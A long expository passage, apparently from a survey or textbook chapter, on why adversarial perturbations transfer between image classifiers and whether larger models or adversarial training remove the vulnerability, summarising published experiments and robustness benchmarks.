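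Random noise also moves an image almost straight off the manifold. Under this theory, noise only slightly longer than r should therefore reverse the label as reliably as an attack, but real networks withstand much longer noise. The direction of a perturbation must matter as well as the distance from the manifold, and the theory assumes, but does not explain, that two networks respond alike to the same direction.

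### Perturbations that transfer also teach

According to the feature explanation, a perturbation transfers because it contains patterns that predict the class. If so, a new network should be able to learn those patterns from the perturbation.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the images from their relabelling experiment, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. They trained five architectures on these images, with labels chosen by the fixed rule, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures normally and attacked them with perturbations made for the ResNet-50.

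The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also more vulnerable to them. This was also true of targeted attacks, which succeed only if the receiving network outputs the class the attacker chose.

The result is a correlation across only five architectures. An architecture might both learn more and be easier to fool because it resembles a ResNet-50 in some other respect. A stronger test would change how well the perturbations transfer while keeping the architecture the same.

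### Perturbations that spare other networks

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) carried out such a test. An ordinary attack that tries to make a network classify a picture of a dog as a plane follows the gradient, part of which may reflect real properties of planes. For example, it might make the picture bluer because planes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to remove that part and keep only what was peculiar to one network.

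The method uses an ensemble of other networks trained for the same task. Let f be the source network, fᵢ the networks in the ensemble, y the correct class and t the target. Instead of minimising only the source network's loss for the target, the attacker minimises

loss(f, x, t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the ensemble predicting the right one. The rest of the procedure is the same as in PGD.

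Nakkiran used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the source and ten more, trained from different random starting weights, as the ensemble. Nakkiran then tested the attacks on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used to make them, and also repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. The last two columns of the table show how often a new network trained on the relabelled images matches the true labels of ordinary test images and how often it matches the shifted labels.

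| Attack and budget | Reaches target class on source | Reaches target class on new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ensemble-sparing, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ensemble-sparing, L2 norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

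The new attack fooled its source network almost as often as PGD did, but it hardly ever fooled another network. Perturbations that exploit one network's peculiarities are therefore easy to find if the attacker looks for them. Ordinary PGD does not penalize directions that also fool other networks.

A new network also learned almost nothing about the true classes from these perturbations. It learned the images' visible content instead, so it scored 75.9% on the shifted labels and 2.5% on the true ones.

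Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which fragile patterns in the data could not explain adversarial examples. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier can still separate them when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including wrong ones, changing each pixel by 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

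This experiment supports Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting can bring a boundary needlessly close to the data. It also shows that networks can have adversarial examples without non-robust features, at least as Nakkiran understands the term. The experiment did not test whether those examples transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that these results did not contradict their claim, which concerned only some adversarial examples. They welcomed the experiment as further evidence about transfer, because making the perturbations unable to transfer had also made them useless for learning. When they added the result to their comparison of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

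They were less persuaded that PGD merely leaks a small amount of feature information. If the leak were small, they argued, a network trained under the fixed rule should rely mainly on the visible content, but in their experiment it relied more on the perturbations. This preference depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD, the new network slightly favoured the true labels under the L2 budget but favoured the shifted ones under the max-norm budget.

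The link between learning and transfer is the best evidence for the feature explanation, but it does not rule out the linear one, because the ensemble removes whatever the networks have in common, whether we describe that as features or as similar weights. In the simple networks that Kumano and colleagues analysed, for example, a perturbation is a weighted sum of training images, so it both resembles other networks' weights and contains information about the classes. The link does count against the idea that when one network misclassifies an input close to an image, other networks are likely to misclassify it too.

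### The same function with different internal activations

Two networks can store information differently and still share adversarial examples. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, illustrate this with a pair of networks that compute exactly the same function. The first turns an image into a list of H activations, φ(x), and then computes the score

f(x) = w·φ(x)

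The second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

This holds for every input, including perturbed ones, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks, however different their activations are.

Now suppose the attacker adds the same perturbation δ directly to each network's activations. The first network's score changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). These changes are equal only if Q preserves the component of δ along w. For example, suppose the first network has two activations and its score equals the first one. The second network has the same activations in the opposite order, so its score equals its second activation. Adding 1 to the first activation in both networks raises the first network's score by 1 but leaves the second's unchanged.

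For a randomly chosen rotation Q, the best perturbation for one network has no systematic effect on the other. The ratio of the two effects is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is approximately

√(2 / (πH))

With 512 activations, the second network's score typically changes by about 3.5% as much as the first's, half the time in the wrong direction. The typical effect shrinks slowly as the number of activations, H, grows, but the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. At H = 512, the probability that the second network's score changes by even half as much as the first's is less than one in 10²⁷.

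Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make networks assign all of them to another chosen class. They computed some perturbations on the pixels and others on the activations of an internal layer, using up to seven networks at once.

Pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on their source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on their source networks but rarely on others. The exceptions came mostly from the first layer tested, where the networks' activations may not yet have diverged much. Using more source networks or larger budgets did not seem to help.

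The perturbation budgets were large, with a max norm of at least 0.25, so the pixel results provide little evidence about faint perturbations. The contrast still supports the main point that transfer depends on models responding similarly to the same pixels and does not require similar activations. This agrees with Stevinson and colleagues' observation that rotating a layer's feature directions leaves their overlaps unchanged.

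The derivation cannot explain why separately trained networks respond alike to perturbed images, because it assumes that they compute the same function everywhere. Training only encourages them to produce similar outputs on images like those in the training set. Nakkiran's perturbations show that their outputs can differ sharply on inputs very close to those images.

### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

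A perturbation reaches a chosen class on a receiving model only if that class overtakes every other one, not just the correct class.

Random shifts in a model's class scores help an untargeted attack and obstruct a targeted one. As a rough example on ImageNet, suppose a transferred perturbation raises the target class's score by 2 and shifts the scores of the other 998 wrong classes at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of these random rises will be about 3.2, so the image may well leave its original class, but it will probably end up in a class other than the target.

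Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argue that targeted transfer is therefore a better test of what two networks have in common. If a perturbation makes both networks output the same chosen class, they probably use similar information in similar ways.

They found that transfer depends heavily on the source model. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target class and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The sources were ResNet50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The table gives the share of images that other networks assigned to the target class. The first three receiving networks are convolutional, ViT is a vision transformer, and the version of CLIP tested also uses a transformer.

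| Source model | Xception | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.9% | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.1 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 1 | 56.1% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a photograph of this size, would change each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step. Training a source model to resist changes that small almost doubled the transfer success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT.

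Transfer improved with the source model's robustness only up to a point. For the convolutional networks, it peaked at a budget of about 0.1 and then declined. The best sources for attacking the transformers were more robust, but transfer to the transformers also eventually declined as robustness increased further.

### What a slightly robust source shares with other networks

To find out why, Springer and colleagues looked at the layer just before the output. They altered one image until its activations in a source network resembled those of an unrelated image, then measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations in a receiving network. If the two networks rely on similar features, the activations should be similar there too. The researchers averaged the results over 9,900 pairs of images.

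In all three models, similarity rose and then fell as the source's robustness budget increased. In VGG16, it was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 at a budget of 0.1, and 0.333 again at a budget of 5. EfficientNet-B4, another convolutional network, followed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.085, 0.237 and 0.074. In ViT, similarity was 0.066 with an ordinary source, peaked at 0.206, and fell to 0.086 at a budget of 5.

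Springer and colleagues conclude that two ordinary networks may have few features in common, and that perturbations can transfer between them by changing a small number of especially fragile ones. A slightly robust network's features overlap more broadly with those of every network they tested. A very robust network lacks many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks computed on it no longer change those features.

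A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose each ordinary network's gradient has a part of length 1 that all networks share and a part of length 3 that is unique to that network. The shared part and the unique parts are all at right angles to one another. Two ordinary networks then have a gradient similarity of 0.1. If slight robustness shrinks the source's unique part to 1, its similarity to an ordinary network rises to 0.22. If further training also shrinks its shared part to 0.2, the similarity drops to 0.06. The similarity therefore rises and then falls, as it does in the experiment.

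The results differ when the receiving network is also robust. Targeted perturbations made for ordinary networks failed against adversarially trained ones, but success increased with the robustness of the source network. To fool a robust network, an attacker probably has to change the robust features it relies on, and a robust source's gradient is more likely to point towards them.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found a similar pattern for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as receiving models, with ordinarily and adversarially trained versions of each. The attack averaged gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph and had a max-norm budget of 16/255. The table gives the receiving models' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

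| Source model | Ordinary receiving model | Adversarially trained receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial training | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The figures can be compared fairly only within each column, because they do not account for differences in the receiving models' accuracy on unaltered images. In both columns, perturbations made for adversarially trained models did more damage. The difference was modest for ordinary receiving models and very large for adversarially trained ones. A defence that protects a model from perturbations made for ordinary networks may therefore protect it much less from those made for another defended network.

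Awad and colleagues saw the advantage of adversarially trained source models in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and also when attacks crossed from one type to the other. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one design.

### Shared backbones, pretraining and data

Most of these experiments vary one property of the models at a time. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied three. They trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, one for each combination of six network designs (backbones), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of training images. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

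Two attacks perturbed 2,000 manipulated pictures, with a max-norm budget of 8/255, to make detectors classify them as authentic. One was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, searched for perturbations that would still work after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks almost always fooled the detectors they were run against. On other detectors, the same perturbations had an average success rate of 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT.

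Mamede and colleagues isolated the effect of each property by comparing pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other recorded properties fixed. The table gives the average increase in success rate, in percentage points.

| Property shared by source and receiving detector | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
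| Same type of manipulation in training | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Same architecture family, but different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All four properties helped perturbations transfer, but their order of importance depended on the attack. Sharing a backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. In Szegedy and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiment, sharing training images mattered more than sharing a design, but the detector results show that this ranking doesn't always hold.

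One possible reason is that a perturbation must depend less on exact pixel positions to survive rotations and shifts. CW-EOT may therefore favour patterns that detectors learned from their data over details of how a particular backbone processes pixels. Mamede and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between shared local geometry and shared representations, but measured neither directly. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary with the random seed.

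The effect of pretraining is relevant to the feature explanation. Perturbations transferred less well between detectors trained for the same final task if their pretraining differed. Patterns learned in pretraining seem to survive later training and remain exploitable by an attacker.

Low average transfer can also make a detector seem safer than it is. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any perturbation from a pool of sources fooled the receiving detector. They excluded sources that had the same backbone or whose training data included all of the receiving detector's manipulated images. On average, at least one perturbation worked on 64.48% of the images. This is an upper limit for that pool, because a real attacker would need feedback from the detector to know which perturbation to use.

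*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that standard attacks computed on public CLIP models reliably transfer to several commercial models that interpret images.

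## Does more model capacity remove the vulnerability?

Capacity is the range of functions that a type of model can represent. If networks are easy to fool because they have too little capacity, larger ones should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear models lack the capacity to resist attack, and that deep networks have enough but ordinary training does not lead them to use it for that purpose.

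### What a linear model cannot represent

Small perturbations of an image have no effect on a model whose score is constant around that image. A linear score w·x stays constant under every small change only if all the weights are zero, and then every image gets the same score. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model cannot be constant near each training image and still separate the classes.

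A network with a hidden layer can do both. Let t be a linear score, and take the function

−1 + 10 · max(0, t + 0.1) − 10 · max(0, t − 0.1)

A network with only two ReLUs can output −1 whenever its input t is below −0.1 and +1 whenever t is above 0.1. More generally, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like if the layer has enough units.

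But flat stretches alone don't make a model resistant. The function above changes sign at t = 0, exactly where the linear model does, so an attacker who can push t past zero still succeeds. To help, extra capacity has to move the decision boundary away from the images, and Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that this can require a much more complicated boundary.

Suppose, for example, that one class has images at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the other has an image at (1, 0.5). A horizontal line at height 0.25 separates them. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.4, a robust classifier must give one label to the whole square around each image. The three squares don't overlap, so such a classifier exists, but its boundary has to bend around the middle square. A straight boundary can't work because (0, 0.4) and (2, 0.4) belong to the first class's squares, while the point halfway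 between them, (1, 0.4), belongs to the other class's square.

The approximation theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Ordinary training optimizes for correct labels on the training images, not on slightly perturbed versions of them. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that resistance to adversarial perturbations must be built into the training procedure.

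### Low capacity does not mean low confidence

One might expect a model with low capacity to be unable to make many different confident predictions. Softmax regression is a counterexample, since it was 79.3% confident on average when adversarial examples fooled it. The RBF network, which also has low capacity, behaves as expected. In its simplest form, a unit with centre μ computes

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

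With β = 0.02, an image 5 units from the centre gives a response of 0.61. If an attacker moves the image 7 units further away, the response drops to 0.06.

A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST test digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits, so rejecting low-confidence predictions could have removed most of the errors. The attack took only one step and was not designed to produce confident errors, so a stronger one might have produced some.

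This caution comes with poor generalisation, because RBF units don't recognise a digit after any significant transformation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine caution with generalisation in deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images. This fitted the trade-off they had proposed between ease of training and resistance to attack.

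The failed designs show that the two goals were hard to achieve together with the training methods of 2014, but not that the goals conflict. Later measurements found that adversarially trained networks are closer to linear than ordinary ones, which also counts against the idea that resistance requires more non-linearity.

### The first adversarial training experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues had more success when they kept the maxout network and changed its training objective to

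½ · loss(θ, x, y) + ½ · loss(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), y)

The first half is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss on a one-step adversarial example.

Adversarial training lowered the network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then widened the layers from 240 units to 1,600. With ordinary training, the wider network overfitted slightly and its error was 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error averaged 0.78% over five runs, in which the researchers used the error on adversarial validation images to choose when to stop.

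Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training and a wider network. Training on random changes of ±ε per pixel still left an error rate of 86.2%, so the direction of the training perturbations mattered. It is less clear how much the extra width contributed, because the paper doesn't report adversarial error for the wide network with ordinary training.

The 17.9% error rate was probably too optimistic. Perturbations made for the original network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than perturbations made from its own gradient. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so the single gradient step probably missed some adversarial examples.

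### Stronger attacks need larger networks

Mądry and colleagues confirmed that training against one step can be misleading. They wrote the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and training chooses the weights that minimize the resulting loss. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one-step attacks produce. They did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues therefore used PGD for the inner maximization.

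"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Perturbations could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the paper compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value.

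With ordinary training, larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the perturbations were small. But PGD reduced accuracy to zero at every size, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). When trained against PGD, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although they could classify digits accurately when trained on unaltered images. Larger networks trained against PGD had lower loss on adversarial examples.

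Under the strongest attack in the study, accuracy was 89.3% for the best MNIST network and 45.8% for the best CIFAR-10 network. Using larger networks and training against stronger attacks also reduced transfer, and the gradients of the source and receiving models became less similar. The CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate against seven-step PGD perturbations computed on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% against those computed on the network itself.

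*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) treats extra capacity as a liability. It reports that the whole first layer of the robust MNIST network only scaled the pixels and applied thresholds, and argues that a network that leaves so much capacity unused can't have needed it.

The objection has some merit for ordinary training, where spare capacity let Nakkiran's ResNet18 fit wrong labels and become vulnerable. But a simple first layer doesn't show that the later layers were unused, and the objection doesn't explain why the smallest networks failed completely under PGD training.

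### Why smooth fitting takes more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason why robust networks need to be large. The classical rule of thumb is that a model needs about n parameters to fit n labels, just as n equations need n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

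They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. If an image has a score of +1, an attacker must move it at least 2/L to bring the score to −1, so a small L guarantees resistance to small perturbations.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and consider one function f chosen before anyone sees the data. The proof assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, under which a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs:

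P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

Here c is a constant, and the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. The average of f must be at least 1 away from one of the two labels, +1 or −1. Ignoring constants, f therefore outputs that label with probability at most exp(−d/L²). About half of the n images have that label, so the probability that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

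Training can choose among many functions, which improves the odds. If a network has p parameters and stores each in b bits, it can represent at most 2^(bp) functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is then at most about

2^(bp) · exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless bp is at least on the order of nd/L². Treating b as a constant and rearranging gives the law:

L ≥ about √(nd/p)

A model with only n parameters must have an L of at least about √d, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. With nd parameters, the bound no longer grows with d.

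The full theorem allows continuous weights, provided they are not enormous and the network's output changes gradually as they change. It also requires some noise in the labels and a training error below the noise level, which means the network has memorised part of the noise. The law does not apply to a network that stops training before its error falls that low, but it still applies to a small network made by compressing a large trained one. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data without the isoperimetry assumption.

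### Applying the law to real images

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so counting every pixel as a dimension gives an nd of 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke instead assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since digits occupy a small part of pixel space, and predicted that robustness would require 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is rough, but it is closer to these results than the classical rule, which gives tens of thousands of parameters.

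They called the comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns the L2 norm and training error, whereas the experiments used the max norm and test images. The prediction also depends heavily on the choice of dimension. For ImageNet, they took an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values and predicted that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any had at the time. With 43 dimensions, the highest of Pope and colleagues' estimates, the same formula gives 600 million, a size that robust networks had already reached.

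The guaranteed constants are also too weak for a dataset as small as MNIST. A version of the theorem in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) applies only if

nε² ≥ 4,096 · ln(16/δ)

where ε is the amount by which the training error beats the noise level, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 60,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε has to be at least 0.63. If 2% of two-class labels were wrong at random, the noise level would be only about 0.08, and ε can't exceed it. For real datasets, then, the law is better read as a rule about how size should scale than as a guarantee.

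Even where the law holds, having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters can suffice by constructing a function that stores every training image xᵢ with its label yᵢ:

f(x) = Σᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖) · yᵢ

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. This is essentially an RBF network with one unit per training image. It fits the training labels smoothly but gives a score of zero to any new image more than 1 away from all the stored ones. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, that is nearly every new image, because such points are typically about 1.4 apart.

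CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million, even without reducing d to the dimension of the manifold. WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width, has 267 million parameters, which is more than the law requires. Yet a version adversarially trained without extra images has a robust accuracy of only 57.14% on the RobustBench leaderboard.

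### Gains from size, data and compute

RobustBench also shows how much size helps under a fixed training recipe. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 8/255 for two recipes from 2021, both of which use synthetic images from generative models. Network size increases from left to right.

| Synthetic training images | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
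|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

In each row, the largest network scores about 7.5 percentage points higher than the smallest. Extra training images can help just as much. In a 2020 training recipe, they raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects systematically. They adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For images of a given quality, the loss followed

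A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E remains however large both become, though better synthetic images lower it.

With good synthetic images, the best use of extra compute was to increase the network's size and the amount of training data at about the same rate. With a hundred times more compute, for example, the network should be about ten times larger and train on about ten times more images. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A WideResNet with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy using the same compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. The study's largest training run set a new record of 73.71%.

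The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the compute of their best model. Extrapolating this far is uncertain, but their small experiment with people gave some support for the plateau.

Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled the best network and classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people would also classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 images as invalid because the attack had made the original class unrecognisable or produced a convincing picture of another class. Excluding those images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.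 A max-norm budget of 8/255 can therefore change what people see in some of these small photographs, at least when the attack targets a robust network, so some of the network's remaining errors are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

The record of 73.71% still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. A modified version of the same network, called MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. The best robust accuracy RobustBench listed for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was 42.66%.

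Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The lack of progress there may therefore reflect a shortage of new entries as well as the difficulty of the problem. The leading ImageNet entry had 62.12% robust accuracy at a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255.

Bunzel also measured how much less accurate robust models are on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model. The gap was 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Part of the gap comes from comparing different architectures, but adversarially trained networks also usually did worse than ordinary networks of the same design.

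Studies that report steady gains from size alone tend to use weaker tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a linear fit in which a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. But that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks, corrupted photographs and similar changes, none of which follow the model's gradient. A large network may be robust to all of these and still fail against PGD, which does follow the gradient.

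*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam-detecting language models of different sizes against different attacks. With a strong gradient-based attack, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to cut the attacker's success rate to 10% or less. With a weaker attack that inserts random text, no model of any size reached that target. As with one-step training on images, extra capacity did not make up for a weak training attack.

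### Capacity, design or training objective

The evidence that vulnerable models have too little capacity comes from networks trained against strong attacks, where very small networks fail and larger ones do better. Avoiding superposition might require still larger networks, since each feature would need its own dimension. But a network with 79 million parameters beat one with 267 million, which suggests that the leading CIFAR-10 models lacked enough data rather than enough parameters. In the concentric-spheres experiment, too, a network with enough capacity became robust only when it had unlimited fresh training points.

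It is harder to judge whether networks are the wrong kind of model. The RBF network's low confidence shows that a different design can fail more safely, and even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks have classes that spread over far more dimensions than natural images do. But the five best entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list are all WideResNets or close variants, and nobody has shown that a very different design would do better. The deep RBF networks of 2014 could not fit their training data, so they did not properly test whether one would.

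The training objective has the clearest effect. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 has a robust accuracy of 0.0% after ordinary training and 67.73% after the best adversarial training listed for it. That recipe also used 20 million synthetic images, but Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% with adversarial training and no extra images. The architecture can evidently represent a much more robust function than ordinary training finds, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

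The usual adversarial objective is itself flawed because it requires the original label for every image within the perturbation budget. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The network then has to learn to label an image "horse" even when the attack has changed it so much that people no longer would.
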